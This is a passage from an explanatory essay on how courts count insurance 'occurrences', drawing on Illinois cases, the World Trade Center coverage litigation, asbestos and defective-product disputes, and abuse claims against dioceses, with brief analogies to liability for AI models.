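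The landowner had made one continuing mistake by leaving the pit unsecured. The Illinois Supreme Court held that injuries from an ongoing failure to act count as one occurrence only if they are close enough in time and space for an average person to see one event. It reasoned that if the continuing mistake were treated as the cause, even two injuries weeks apart would be one occurrence, and an owner who had bought a per-occurrence limit could not have intended that.

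The court counted two occurrences, although the boys' bodies were touching when searchers found them. It did so because the insurer had to prove that the deaths were closely linked, and nobody could establish whether the boys had become trapped seconds, minutes or longer apart. The ruling gave their families another $1 million. A New Jersey court had counted one occurrence on similar facts, when one brother fell into a neglected swimming pool and the other fell in immediately after leaning in to help him.

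In Illinois, the time-and-space limit does not apply to every accident. The legal blog InsureReinsure reported that an appeals court declined to use it in a case where a porch collapsed and injured several people. The court treated the injuries as one occurrence because they all came from one distinct incident.

### Do courts pick the cause that gives the result they want?

Critics of the cause test argue that judges decide who should win and then choose a cause to match. Murray compares two cases in which doctors repeatedly missed chances to correct a mistake. An Arizona court counted two occurrences because the failures came on separate days, while a federal court in Illinois counted one, and the insurer lost both cases. In a Florida case, a gunman at a restaurant fired two nearly simultaneous shots. The state's highest court counted two occurrences, which raised the available insurance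 from $500,000 to $1 million.

The decisions from the three states fit this pattern only in part. *EOTT*, *Johnson* and *Addison* favored policyholders or injured people, but insurers won *Nicor*, *B.H.D.* and *Apex*. *Nicor* is the best evidence against the charge. The trial judge had already found a single systematic failure, so a court determined to help the policyholder could have agreed with that finding.

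Courts may also have a legitimate reason to side with policyholders. They generally interpret ambiguous wording against the insurer that drafted it. Policyholders are sometimes better off with one occurrence and sometimes with several, so this rule alone can produce inconsistent counts. But Murray found that few of the courts he studied admitted to relying on it, and most called the wording clear instead.

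Even a judge with no preference about the result must decide how far back to trace the causes of the losses. Murray borrows a comparison with a wartime convoy, in which the ships' crews would regard each sinking as a separate occurrence, while an admiral at headquarters might see one attack. InsureReinsure makes the similar point that anyone who looks far enough back will find a cause that all the losses share.

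Defenders of the test reply that the wording of a policy limits this freedom. In the courthouse case, the policy let the policyholder combine earthquake or flood losses that occurred within a 72-hour period. Combining the fires as well would have made that clause pointless. New York courts apply the unfortunate-event test only when the policy does not settle the matter, and the parties may agree to group incidents in another way, as the New York Appellate Division confirmed in *Mt. McKinley Ins. Co. v Corning Inc.*

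This answer is good where the parties wrote specific aggregating words, but weaker for the common policies that refer only to an "accident" or an "event". General aggregating words may not help much. Nicor's later policies had a clause that combined damage from the same conditions and its earlier ones did not, but the court counted 195 occurrences under both.

The purpose of the insurance can narrow the choice further. A liability policy covers the policyholder's own legal responsibility, so a court has a reason to count the acts that created it. The *Nicor* court used this reasoning to reconcile two earlier Illinois decisions. In one, a restaurant that served contaminated food was liable for each serving; in the other, a manufacturer of asbestos products was liable for making and selling them, not for each later installation. Pennsylvania's highest court similarly counted one occurrence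 when a man shot several people and the victims sued his parents for negligently failing to prevent it. IRMI's *Variations on a Theme* explains that the court counted the parents' negligence rather than the shootings because the policy insured the parents, who had no control over each shot.

That approach does not work for property insurance, because the policyholder is usually the victim and has done nothing to be liable for. The *EOTT* court relied instead on what a buyer would reasonably expect, a standard that Murray considers too vague to restrain judges. He proposes replacing the cause test with statistical independence, under which losses would be separate occurrences if one did not affect the probability of another. Insurers already assume this independence when they set premiums. Thefts by an organized group would probably count together. Spills by a technician who stumbled in two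 different houses would probably count separately, since the first stumble has little bearing on the chance of the second spill. However, courts would need data on how losses are related, and Murray acknowledges that unforeseen kinds of loss would be a problem.

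## The World Trade Center dispute: one occurrence or two

On September 11, 2001, terrorists flew an airliner into one tower of the World Trade Center and, sixteen minutes later, another into the second. Both towers collapsed. The developer Larry Silverstein's company, Silverstein Properties, had leased the site that summer and insured it for about $3.5 billion per occurrence. The company and its insurers agreed that the loss was far larger than that. The insurers owed at most $3.5 billion if the attacks were one occurrence and up to $7 billion if they were two.

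Nobody disputed that the terrorists had followed one plan and used two aircraft to destroy two buildings. The courts still counted the attack as one occurrence for some insurers, who had to pay once, and as two for others, who had to pay twice.

### Insurance without a final policy

Silverstein Properties won a 99-year lease in the spring of 2001, and the site's owner, the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, required it to buy insurance. Silverstein's broker, Willis of New York, arranged cover from about two dozen insurers in a primary layer and eleven layers above it. By the end of July the insurers had committed to provide this cover, but only Allianz had issued a final policy before the attacks. The rest were covering the site under binders, which are temporary contracts that provide cover while the two sides settle the full wording.

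Binders are enforceable but incomplete, and these did not define "occurrence". The courts had to work out for each insurer which standard policy form the two sides had meant to use until the final policy was issued. Willis had sent many of the insurers its own draft, the WilProp form, which defined the word broadly. Travelers insisted on its own form, which did not define the word. Willis and Travelers were still negotiating changes to that form when the towers fell, and Travelers issued its final policy three days later.

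Willis, Silverstein's broker, had written the WilProp form to favor policyholders, since a broad definition of "occurrence" usually means fewer deductibles. With a loss this far above the limit, the definition favored the insurers instead, so they relied on it and Silverstein tried to avoid it. Walker (2006), in *SR International Business Insurance v. World Trade Center Properties, LLC*, the second of two appeal rulings in the case, called the form's benefit to the insurers a "perverse effect".

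Silverstein's lawyers pointed to an industry practice called following the form, in which the other insurers in a program accept the wording a lead insurer negotiates. They argued that Travelers was the lead, so its final policy applied to the others too. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, rejected this argument in September 2003 in a dispute with three insurers: Hartford, St. Paul and one division of Royal. The court explained in *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company* (OpenJurist) that the binder in force on the day of a loss decides what an insurer owes, and that a policy another company issues afterward cannot change it.

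WilProp was the only form Willis had given these three insurers before they committed themselves. St. Paul's underwriter had not reviewed it, but the court held that a company is still bound by terms it accepts without reading. The court also cited an email of August 3, 2001, in which a Willis executive wrote that insurers other than Travelers "have signed binders based on WilProp". He wrote it before the attacks, when nobody had a reason to slant the point, so it is better evidence than anything the parties said afterward.

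### "One series of similar causes"

The WilProp form added together all losses attributable, directly or indirectly, "to one cause or to one series of similar causes" and treated them as one occurrence, "irrespective of the period of time or area" involved. Silverstein argued that even this wording was ambiguous. The Second Circuit disagreed and held that the attacks were one occurrence as a matter of law, meaning that the answer was clear enough for judges to decide without a jury. It wrote that any reasonable person would see two deliberate crashes under a single coordinated plan as "at the least" a series of similar causes.

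The court did not have to decide whether the attacks had one cause or two, because the definition included the word "series". Even if each crash was a separate cause, the two were plainly similar, and the plan linked them. Silverstein also could not rely on the sixteen minutes between the crashes or the distance between the towers, since the definition made time and area irrelevant.

The ruling leaves open how much the plan mattered. The definition required a series of similar causes and did not mention a plan, but the court relied on one in applying it. The court did not need to consider whether attacks by two unconnected hijackers on the same morning would also have been a "series".

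### A word without a definition

In the dispute with Travelers, Silverstein asked for a ruling without a trial. Its lawyers argued that "occurrence," when a policy did not define it, had a settled meaning under New York law, which was the direct physical cause of a loss. They said there were two occurrences because two aircraft had struck two buildings. They relied mainly on *Johnson*, the case about two basement walls, which established the unfortunate-event test.

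The Second Circuit found no such settled meaning. *Johnson* concerned liability insurance, where a court counts the policyholder's negligent acts rather than the rainstorm that contributed to the damage. Courts in liability cases also want injured strangers to be compensated, and counting more occurrences often helps those people. Property insurance, by contrast, protects the owner against outside dangers such as fire, flood and deliberate attack, and the owner can choose in advance how much cover to buy.

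Murray rejects this distinction. He points out that property and liability policies often use the same or nearly the same words, and that insurers make the same statistical assumptions when they sell either kind. This is a fair objection to giving "occurrence" two fixed meanings, but a weaker objection to the court's conclusion that the word had no fixed meaning in property insurance.

The judges thought that even if *Johnson* had applied, it would not have settled the number of occurrences. The test depends on the event that triggers the insurance, and the Travelers form insured against "direct physical loss or damage" resulting from a covered cause. A jury could decide that the triggering event was the damage to each tower, or that it was the covered cause and that this cause was one terrorist attack.

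The closest precedent was *Newmont Mines v. Hanover*, a 1986 property case in which two sections of a roof collapsed under heavy snow several days apart. A jury counted two occurrences. The Second Circuit upheld that verdict because the evidence supported it, but declined to adopt a single definition of "occurrence." In the World Trade Center case, the court again left the count to a jury, which would have to decide what Travelers and Silverstein had intended.

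The question was strange because the two sides had apparently not discussed the point. When Willis compared its form with the Travelers form that summer, it listed more than 76 differences to negotiate but left out that one form defined "occurrence" and the other did not.

### The first trial: which form applied

Judge Michael Mukasey divided the remaining disputes into two trials, both held in 2004. In the first, twelve insurers and twenty syndicates from the Lloyd's of London insurance market claimed that the WilProp form governed their binders. The Second Circuit had already held that the attack was one occurrence under that form, so the jury did not have to decide the number of occurrences. The trial lasted ten weeks and the deliberations more than two, according to Simpson Thacher's *Second Circuit Affirms Trial Court in World Trade Center Suit* (2006), a notice from Swiss Re's lawyers.

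The jury found that WilProp governed the coverage of nine of the twelve insurers and all twenty syndicates. It found against Zurich, Twin City and a second division of Royal, so those three had to go to the second trial.

Swiss Re's case was the hardest, and it involved the most money because Swiss Re had provided about a quarter of the total cover. According to Walker, Swiss Re accepted a binder based on WilProp on July 9. On July 23, Willis emailed a revised version with an attachment labeled only "form". The attachment was the Travelers form, but Willis did not mention it when the two companies spoke by phone that day. Swiss Re signed the revised binder three days later. Its underwriter testified that he had opened the file, scanned through it and taken it for another copy of WilProp.

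The jurors spent most of five days on Swiss Re alone. A second payment of close to $900 million depended on what one underwriter and one broker understood by an email attachment. The jurors asked the judge whether a company could agree to a new form by staying silent. He answered that the original agreement continued until both sides agreed to drop it, and shortly afterward the jurors found for Swiss Re.

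PropertyCasualty360's *Silversteins World Trade Center Claim* (2004) calculated that insurers responsible for more than $1.9 billion of the $2.1 billion at stake in this trial would now pay only once. Together with earlier rulings and some settlements, the verdicts cut the most Silverstein could recover from about $7 billion to $4.68 billion, the figure Insurance Times gave.

### The second trial: one plan or two crashes

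Nine insurers remained, the three that had lost the first trial and six that had never claimed to be using WilProp. PropertyCasualty360's *WTC Jury Finds Attacks Are Two Events* (2004) put their combined share at $1.132 billion of the $3.55 billion program. The Travelers form did not define "occurrence". At least five of the other insurers used forms that defined it as a loss, or a series of losses, arising out of one "event", but did not define "event".

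The insurers had a strong argument for one occurrence. A single group had planned both crashes, so the second was not a coincidence, as a second storm or careless driver might be. The group used the same method each time and struck the same complex twice within sixteen minutes. A Travelers underwriter had testified before the trial that the industry treats all loss from one overriding cause as one occurrence. A forms specialist at Willis, Silverstein's own broker, did not think the WilProp definition departed from the usual meaning of "occurrence".

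The damage was also hard to divide between the two crashes. According to Derrington's *Occurrences*, the collapse of the towers was a continuation of the initial damage and also destroyed other buildings in the complex. Anyone counting each crash as a separate occurrence would have to decide which one was responsible for the loss of each of those buildings.

Silverstein's case started from the physical facts. The terrorists hijacked two aircraft and struck two buildings, and the first impact did not damage the second tower. If passengers had overpowered the second group of hijackers, the first crash would still have happened. Silverstein told the press after the trial that "two separate airplanes at two separate times" meant two occurrences (Claims Journal, 2004). The policies covered "physical loss or damage," a phrase that describes an impact better than a plan made months earlier and far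 away.

Counting occurrences by plan also has awkward results. The same plan included the crashes at the Pentagon and in Pennsylvania. If a shared plan is enough to make one occurrence, an owner with insured property in both New York and Virginia would have suffered a single occurrence in two places more than 200 miles apart. Insurers can accept that result, and the WilProp wording seems to require it, but an ordinary buyer might not expect it from the word "occurrence" alone.

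Silverstein also relied on an expert witness, Jeffrey McKinley, who had worked in the insurance industry for 31 years. He testified that insurers tie an occurrence to a physical cause in their forms because a narrow definition lets them collect more deductibles. When they want to combine losses from a long-lasting danger, he said, they add an "hours clause", which treats all the damage from a hurricane, for example, as one occurrence if it happens within a set period such as 72 hours. Most of the nine insurers had such clauses, but none of the clauses specifically mentioned aircraft, fire or terrorism.

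This was good evidence of what insurers usually want from their wording, but weaker evidence of what anyone had intended for a coordinated attack, because McKinley knew of no case in which the industry had applied this practice to terrorism.

Allianz thought that its own hours clause covered the attacks, because the clause combined losses from "vandalism and malicious mischief" over 72 hours. Judge John Martin, who handled the case before Mukasey, had already refused to decide the point without a jury. He compared the attacks to Pearl Harbor, which also fits a dictionary definition of malicious mischief but is hardly ever described that way.

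More embarrassingly for Travelers, it had insisted in the California courthouse case that one arsonist's fires were four occurrences, each with its own deductible. Two of those fires broke out minutes apart in nearby buildings. The federal appeals court in California ruled for Travelers' side on September 11, 2001. The executive who had managed the courthouse claim was also responsible for the World Trade Center claim, and Mukasey let Silverstein's lawyers question him about the comparison. The arsonist, unlike the hijackers, had no proven overall plan, but Travelers had argued for counting fires by building when that reduced what it owed.

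On December 6, after eleven days of deliberation, the jury found two occurrences for all nine insurers. This doubled their combined maximum from $1.132 billion to $2.264 billion, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Insurers Win One, Lose One In WTC Trials* (2004). The $4.68 billion ceiling is one full payment of the $3.55 billion program plus a second payment of $1.132 billion from these nine. Robert Hartwig, chief economist of an insurance trade group, doubted that the verdict would set a wider precedent. He told Bagli (2004) that the jurors had seen room for doubt about the definition because the parties had not finished negotiating all the policies.

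### Why the appeals court upheld both answers

Both sides appealed the verdicts they had lost, and the Second Circuit upheld all of them on October 18, 2006. Silverstein and the insurers each argued that such different results must come from a legal error, because everyone had wanted the whole program to use the same terms. Walker answered that uniform terms were the goal for the final policies. The attacks came before the parties had reached it, while different insurers were still using forms "designed with different interests in mind".

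| Wording that governed | Insurers included | Occurrences | Who decided the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| "One series of similar causes" (WilProp) | Hartford, St. Paul, Swiss Re, the Lloyd's syndicates | One | Judges, as a matter of law |
| Losses arising out of one "event" | Allianz, Zurich, Twin City | Two | Jury |
| No definition | Travelers | Two | Jury |

The insurers with "event" in their forms had argued that they should win without a jury because the attack was an event and the destruction arose out of it. The court replied that the word has at least two reasonable meanings. The attacks were one event if the word means "all related phenomena", but each crash was a separate event if it means "a physical phenomenon". The narrower meaning would still have combined some losses. For instance, if a single aircraft had damaged both towers, that would have been one occurrence.

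So a phrase like "one event" did not settle how many occurrences there were, even though it looks like a definition. The phrase "single incident" in the AI laws is much closer to "one event" than to the WilProp wording. The judges did call it "a close question" whether McKinley's evidence about the industry's understanding covered "event" as well as "occurrence". He had agreed only that there was a general understanding of the word, and New York law requires proof of a fixed one.

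The court held only that the evidence was strong enough for a reasonable jury to find two occurrences under these forms, not that two was the correct count. In 2003 it had written that a jury could equally find "a single, continuous, planned event", so it would probably also have upheld a verdict of one occurrence for Travelers. Murray therefore overstates the result when he writes that New York's background law made the attacks two occurrences. The law left the number to the jury, which decided it after hearing evidence about these particular contracts.

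The policy wording explains why Hartford paid once and Travelers could owe twice for the same attacks, but it settled the number of occurrences only for Hartford. Kendall's *World Trade Center* explains that English law on such disputes also begins with the terms of each contract.

### The 2007 settlement

After the appeal, the parties still disagreed about the size and timing of the payments, and several insurers had refused to recognize an agreement under which Silverstein shared the rebuilding and the insurance money with the Port Authority. On May 23, 2007, New York's governor, Eliot Spitzer, and its insurance superintendent announced that seven insurers would pay a further $2 billion to settle all the remaining cases. Insurers had already paid about $2.55 billion (Westfeldt, 2007, *$2B settlement reached in WTC insurance case*), so the total came to about $4.55 billion, roughly $130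 million less than the maximum the courts had allowed.

To reach the settlement, Silverstein gave up $500 million in interest that it said the insurers owed for paying late, according to JURIST's *World Trade Center insurance settlement reached* (2007). The insurers, in turn, dropped their argument that they could wait to pay until the rebuilding was finished in 2012. By then the two sides had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on legal fees and other court costs, according to Claims Journal (2007).

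The settlement gives little idea of what the companies thought the counting question was worth. All seven companies that paid, including Swiss Re and Wausau, which had both won on that question, agreed to keep their individual shares secret.

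## Asbestos and defective products: one decision, many injuries

In the World Trade Center case, the courts had to choose between one occurrence and two. When one product injures thousands of people, the possible answers can run from one to 200,000. A company decides to make the product, sells it to many customers over several years, and people come into contact with it at different times and places. A court could count any of three things:

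- the decision to make the product, or to sell it without a warning, which usually gives one occurrence;
- each sale or shipment;
- each person's exposure to the product, which gives roughly as many occurrences as there are victims.

### The decision to make or sell

Asbestos is a heat-resistant mineral whose fibers can cause lung disease decades after someone breathes them in. From 1948 to 1958, Owens-Illinois sold an asbestos insulation product called Kaylo. Thousands of people later sued the company. Aetna had insured it from 1963 to 1977, with a deductible of $100,000 per occurrence that rose to $250,000 in 1971. No claimant had yet won as much as the deductible, so Aetna owed nothing if each claim counted as a separate occurrence.

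In *Owens-Illinois, Inc. v. Aetna Casualty & Surety Co*, Hogan (1984), a federal trial judge in Washington, D.C., counted the manufacture and sale of the asbestos product Kaylo as one occurrence, so Owens-Illinois had to bear only one deductible under a policy. He stressed that the company's 1972 insurance covered up to $20 million per occurrence, and he could not imagine one person's injury costing that much. He reasoned that the parties must have expected that a single cause might hurt many people. He also refused to let Aetna investigate how each person had come into contact with asbestos, which might have involved tens of thousands of claimants.

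The argument from the limit is weaker than it looks, because the limit would have had a use even if the asbestos claims counted separately. For example, a single factory explosion could injure hundreds of people and cost $20 million.

Hogan also relied on Moore (1976), in *Champion International Corporation v. Continental Casualty Company*. Champion had sold vinyl-covered panels to 26 makers of houseboats, campers and similar vehicles. The panels split apart in about 1,400 vehicles, and Champion paid roughly $1.5 million in settlements. Its insurer, Continental, argued that there were 1,400 occurrences. Champion would then have had to pay the whole bill, because the settlement cost for each vehicle was no more than the $5,000 deductible. The Second Circuit counted one occurrence, and Continental had to pay its full $1 million limit. Moore gave weight to Champion's choice of a deductible for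 each occurrence instead of each claim.

Judge Jon Newman dissented. He pointed out that one event can produce one claim or many, so choosing "per occurrence" does not help anyone count the events. The majority had described the occurrence as the delivery of defective panels, but Champion had made at least 26 deliveries, and probably many more, because it sold in small lots. The Second Circuit limited the ruling in a 1995 case about asbestos in buildings. It counted each installation as an occurrence and noted that in *Champion* it had considered only two possible answers, one and 1,400.

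Some insurers have agreed without dispute to count many asbestos claims as one occurrence. By the end of 1992, Owens-Corning, another insulation maker, faced more than 85,300 claims. It attributed them all to its decision to make and sell asbestos products, and its excess insurer began paying on that basis, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio's *International Surplus Ins. v. Underwriters at Lloyd* (1994). The insurer also had a stake in how its reinsurers counted the claims, because reinsurance covered slightly more than half of its $410 million exposure.

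A product's harms are not independent, which is a good reason to count them together. If Kaylo was dangerous, it was dangerous to everyone who breathed it. Under Murray's proposed test of statistical independence, the claims would probably be one occurrence. But it is also very easy to name a decision as the cause. A federal judge in Virginia rejected a railroad's attempt to treat its general negligence as the single cause of hearing loss among employees who had worked in many places over many years. He warned that accepting such a general cause would turn the cause test into a "rubber stamp" for coverage. A similar objection applies to treating the release of an AI model as the single cause of everything people later do with it.

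### Each sale or shipment

Two cases about poisoned animals support a count between these extremes. Maurice Pincoffs Company brought 110,000 pounds of Argentine canary seed into Houston in January 1968 and sold it, still in its original bags, to eight dealers in Texas and Oklahoma. The seed apparently contained an insecticide, and many birds died. Pincoffs's main insurer, St. Paul, covered up to $50,000 per occurrence and $100,000 in total. St. Paul settled with 46 claimants for a total of $50,000, then stopped paying, arguing that the contamination was one occurrence. A second insurer, which covered Pincoffs's losses above St. Paul's limits, argued that St. Paul still owed another $50,000.

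Roney (1971), in *Maurice Pincoffs Company v. St. Paul Fire and Marine Insurance Company*, agreed and counted eight occurrences, one for each sale. Writing for a federal appeals court, he reasoned that the contamination alone had not made Pincoffs liable, since the company would have owed nothing if it had destroyed the seed. He added that St. Paul's approach could also produce absurdly high counts. If several people had contaminated the same seed before Pincoffs sold it, that approach would find several occurrences even if only one bird had died after one meal.

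In the second case, Michigan Chemical made a livestock feed supplement called Nutrimaster and a toxic flame retardant called Firemaster, and packed both in nearly identical brown bags. On May 2, 1973, it mistakenly sent flame retardant to a farm supplier, which mixed it into feed. The contamination led to the destruction of 28,679 cattle and more than 12,000 other animals. Michigan Chemical and the supplier paid more than $45 million in claims.

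Michigan Chemical had $28 million of insurance per occurrence, with the same cap for each year. The company argued that each farmer's claim was a separate occurrence. Since animals were harmed in both 1973 and 1974, this would let it draw on two years of cover, or $56 million. The insurers argued that one wrong shipment had caused all the harm, which would limit them to $28 million.

*Michigan Chemical Corporation v. American Home Assurance Company* (Contie, 1984) followed *Pincoffs* and counted each wrong shipment separately. The appeals court sent the case back to the trial court to find out how many there had been. The trial court found one (*Michigan Chemical Corp. v. Travelers Indem. Co*, U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan, 1986), so counting shipments gave the same number as counting the original mistake.

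Judge Damon Keith's dissent relied on the policy's product liability section, which covered an occurrence only if it happened away from the company's premises, after the goods had left its hands. A shipping mistake happens at the plant, so Keith thought the occurrence had to be the later damage. Contie answered that insurance lawyers use the word in two senses. The cause determines how many occurrences there were, while the injury determines when and where they happened. This distinction explains the results of earlier cases, but an ordinary insurance buyer would hardly expect one word to have both meanings.

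One advantage of counting by sale is that a sale is the policyholder's own act, with a date and an invoice. But the count then depends on how the company distributes its goods. If Pincoffs had sold all the seed to one wholesaler, which then supplied the same eight dealers, the same bird deaths would have counted as one occurrence. Counting by sale is also difficult when a product is sold continuously for a decade, because a worker who breathed dust from many deliveries may be unable to show which sale the harmful fibers came from.

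### Each person's exposure

The case with the most claims was against Metropolitan Life, an insurer that had not made or sold asbestos but had researched its health effects from the 1930s. About 200,000 people accused the company of failing to publicize the dangers, and some also accused it of distorting the results. It settled about half the claims for an average of $2,500, or about $250 million in total. Its excess insurers owed money only on an occurrence that cost more than $25 million. The settlements came to ten times that amount if the failure to warn was one occurrence, but if each claim was a separate occurrence, the average cost was far below it.

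Katz (2001), in *Metropolitan Life Insurance v. Aetna Casualty & Surety Co*, refused to count the claims as a single occurrence, so the excess insurers owed nothing. Writing for Connecticut's highest court, she held that an occurrence is something that takes place unexpectedly, whereas the alleged silence was a pattern of conduct lasting sixty years. Between the silence and the injuries, other people had made the asbestos, installed it and employed the claimants, and the final step was each person's exposure. She based this reasoning partly on a Second Circuit case about some 5,000 people who had worked on a shipping line's vessels. That court had compared asbestos on a ship to a slippery deck, which is a condition rather than an event.

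Katz's argument has the same form as Roney's argument for counting sales. Roney wrote that Pincoffs would have owed nothing without a sale, and Katz wrote that Metropolitan would have owed nothing if nobody had come into contact with asbestos. Both statements are true, but the same can be said of every necessary step in a chain of causes, including the first decision to make the product, so a court still has to choose which step to count. Katz's rule of counting the last one is at least predictable, although with asbestos the last step is so close to the injury that the rule can look like the effect test.

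New York's highest court reached the same result for a manufacturer in *Appalachian Insurance Company v. General Electric Company* (Graffeo, 2007). General Electric (GE) had sold turbines with asbestos insulation and wanted to group the resulting claims to reach its excess insurance. Its primary insurer covered $5 million per occurrence with no overall cap, but GE reimbursed that insurer for what it paid, as Law Journal Newsletters' *Grouping Language in NY After GE Footnote Number Three* (2010) explains. GE was therefore paying the first $5 million of each occurrence itself, and could reach the excess insurance only if an occurrence exceeded that amount. It proposed treating all claims involving the same type of product as one occurrence. The excess insurers had objected when the primary insurer began grouping claims this way, according to Simpson Thacher.

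New York's highest court applied the unfortunate-event test and counted each claimant separately because their exposure histories differed so much (Mondaq's *New York High Court Links Number of Occurrences to Individual Asbestos Exposure*). It left in place the ruling in *Appalachian Ins. Co. v General Elec. Co* (New York Appellate Division, First Department, 2005), under which certain excess insurers owed nothing on any single claim of $5 million or less.

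In *Plastics Eng'g Co. v. Liberty Mut. Ins* (2009), the Wisconsin Supreme Court also counted occurrences by claimant, but this time the policyholder wanted that result. Plastics Engineering had sold asbestos compounds from about 1950 to 1983. Its insurer, Liberty Mutual, had paid about $14.3 million in claims by the end of 2005 and argued that selling the compounds without a warning was one occurrence.

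The number of occurrences affected total coverage across several years, because some policies reduced a later year's limit by whatever the insurer had already paid for the same occurrence. It made little difference within a single year, since most of the basic policies covered $500,000 per occurrence and $500,000 per year. If all the claims were one occurrence, many years of insurance would shrink to little more than one year's worth. Chief Justice Shirley Abrahamson's concurrence in *Plastics Engineering Co. v. Liberty Mutual Insurance* gives Liberty Mutual's figure for that total as one basic policy of $500,000 and one excess policy of $10 million. If each claimant was a separate occurrence, only earlier payments for that same person would reduce the limit.

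The Wisconsin court used the cause test, as Hogan had, but sharing a test did little to determine the result. Hogan treated the manufacture and sale of Kaylo as the cause, while the Wisconsin judges chose each person's repeated contact with asbestos.

### Who argued for which count

| Policyholder | Size of the problem | Main insurance terms | Policyholder's count | Insurers' count | Court's count |
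|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owens-Illinois | Thousands of lawsuits | Deductible of $100,000, later $250,000 | One | One per claimant | One |
| Champion | 1,400 vehicles | $5,000 deductible | One | 1,400 | One |
| Pincoffs | 46 claims settled, others open | $50,000 limit per occurrence, $100,000 in total | Took no side on appeal | One (main insurer); several (excess insurer) | Eight |
| Michigan Chemical | Hundreds of claims | $28 million limit per occurrence and per year | One per claim | One | One per wrong shipment |
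| Metropolitan Life | About 200,000 claims | Cover starts above $25 million per occurrence | One | One per claimant | One per exposure |
| General Electric | Claims from turbines at many sites | Cover starts above $5 million per occurrence | One per product | One per claimant | One per claimant |
| Plastics Engineering | $14.3 million paid | $500,000 basic limit in most years | One per claimant | One | One per claimant |

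In 1984, Aetna argued against Owens-Illinois that there was one occurrence per claimant, and against Michigan Chemical that there was a single occurrence. The positions are not strictly contradictory, since Michigan Chemical's case involved one wrong delivery and Owens-Illinois's involved ten years of manufacturing, but each was also the cheaper one for Aetna. Policyholders also took both sides. GE and Metropolitan Life had opposed counting by claimant, but United Policyholders, a group that represents insurance buyers, supported it in a brief summarized in its *Plastics Engineering Company vs. Liberty Mutual Insurance Company*.

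Newman had warned about this in *Champion*. If a distributor sold defective tires and 1,400 cars crashed, each causing a serious injury, the distributor would want 1,400 occurrences, but its insurer could cite the ruling that had just helped Champion. Contie accepted that consequence in *Michigan Chemical*, writing that once courts have settled a rule, either side may use it.

### "Continuous or repeated exposure"

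Many American liability policies treat all injury and damage from "continuous or repeated exposure to substantially the same general conditions" as one occurrence. This provision was meant for harm that develops slowly. It was in the policies of Owens-Illinois, Champion, Metropolitan Life and Plastics Engineering, and the courts interpreted it in three different ways.

Suppose 1,000 people fall ill after working with a product at ten plants, 100 at each plant over the same period. Each claim costs $50,000. The insurance has a $250,000 deductible and a $20 million limit per occurrence, with no yearly cap.

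| What the sentence joins | Occurrences | Cost of each | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone the product harmed | 1 | $50 million | $20 million |
| People at the same place at about the same time | 10 | $5 million | $47.5 million |
| One person's own exposures | 1,000 | $50,000 | Nothing |

Hogan gave the sentence its widest meaning. Because it came after a statement that the limit applied "regardless of the number" of people hurt or claims made, he concluded that a court should look at the common source of the injuries. Moore went further in *Champion* and found the necessary "exposure" in the sale of the panels. Newman called this closer to a pun than an interpretation, because selling the panels exposed Champion to lawsuits, while the sentence was about people or property exposed to something harmful, such as heat or radiation.

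Katz chose the middle meaning. She observed that workers are exposed to asbestos, not to a failure to warn, and that different workplaces over sixty years are not the same general conditions. On her reading, the sentence could still combine claims from workers exposed at one plant at roughly the same time. This was part of her answer to Metropolitan's complaint that her approach would destroy excess insurance for mass injuries. Metropolitan never asked for a count by plant, perhaps because it would not have helped. At $2,500 per claim, a single plant would have needed more than 10,000 claims to pass $25 million.

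The standard sentence does not mention a shared location, and Liberty Mutual argued in Wisconsin that adding that requirement would rewrite the contract. Some insurers did include it. Continental's excess policy for Champion referred to conditions "existing at or emanating from each premises location". Newman treated those words as evidence of what the standard sentence meant, but they could equally suggest that insurers knew how to require a shared location and left that requirement out of the standard version.

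The Wisconsin court avoided that dispute by choosing the narrowest meaning, that workers cannot claim a new occurrence each time they breathe in dust. This reading fits the facts of that case, in which people were exposed to the product in different places. It is harder to defend as a general rule, because the sentence refers to "all bodily injury" and not to one person's injury. It also makes the sentence nearly redundant in courts that would treat a worker's later exposures as part of the first one without it, as the Second Circuit did in the shipping case.

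Since the GE decision, a New York appeals court has left room for the middle meaning. Thousands of people sued Corning over two asbestos products, and its insurers asked the court to rule that every claim was a separate occurrence. The court refused. Gibbons Law Alert's *New York Appeals Court Allows Grouping of Claims to Avoid Individual Deductibles* reports that the judges thought the policy wording could allow Corning to group claims from a common location or about the same time. They let the parties look for evidence of what both sides had intended, including the insurers' underwriting guidelines.

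## Sexual abuse claims against institutions

A diocese, school or foster care agency that faces a sexual abuse lawsuit usually did not commit the harmful acts itself. The claim is that it hired or supervised the abuser negligently and so failed to prevent them, much as someone might accuse an AI developer of failing to stop misuse of its model. A court can count the institution's one failure, the abuser's many acts, or something in between. Reavley (1994), in *Society of the Roman Catholic Church v. Interstate Fire & Casualty Co*, listed four possibilities for a diocese, and said there were others:

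- its continuing failure to supervise a priest;
- its failure to supervise him with respect to each child;
- its failure to supervise him with respect to each act;
- each time it learned something that should have made it step in.

How much each party pays often depends on a self-insured retention, which works like a deductible. In *Roman Catholic Diocese v. Lee* (O'Brien 1997), an Illinois diocese had settled one family's claims for $450,000. For each occurrence, the diocese paid the first $75,000, its primary insurers the next $100,000, and an excess insurer the rest. The trial court found one occurrence, which left the excess insurer with $275,000 to pay. The appeals court found two, one in each of two policy years. If the settlement is split evenly between the years, the excess insurer's share falls to $100,000 and the diocese's rises from $75,000 to $150,000.

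### The argument from a single failure

The case for one occurrence has three steps:

1. The institution's only wrong is its failure to supervise. The crimes are the abuser's.
2. The insurance covers the institution's liability for its own wrong, and excludes intentional crimes.
3. A court should therefore count the institution's wrong, and there was only one.

Judge Moran accepted this argument at trial in *Lee v. Interstate Fire & Cas. Co.* (1993), a case about the Diocese of Providence, Rhode Island. Liberty Mutual took it furthest in *Diocese of Duluth v. Liberty Mutual Group* (2017), in the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Minnesota, where it argued that one continuing failure was one occurrence even with several priests and several victims. Another insurer in that case compared poor supervision to making asbestos products, which a federal court in Minnesota had counted as a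 single cause.

One objection is that a failure to supervise injures nobody until somebody commits a further act. A diocese that never checks on a harmless priest, for example, owes nothing. On this view, the failure is only a background condition, and a court should count the acts that caused the injuries. The *Nicor* rule on intervening human acts supports the same conclusion.

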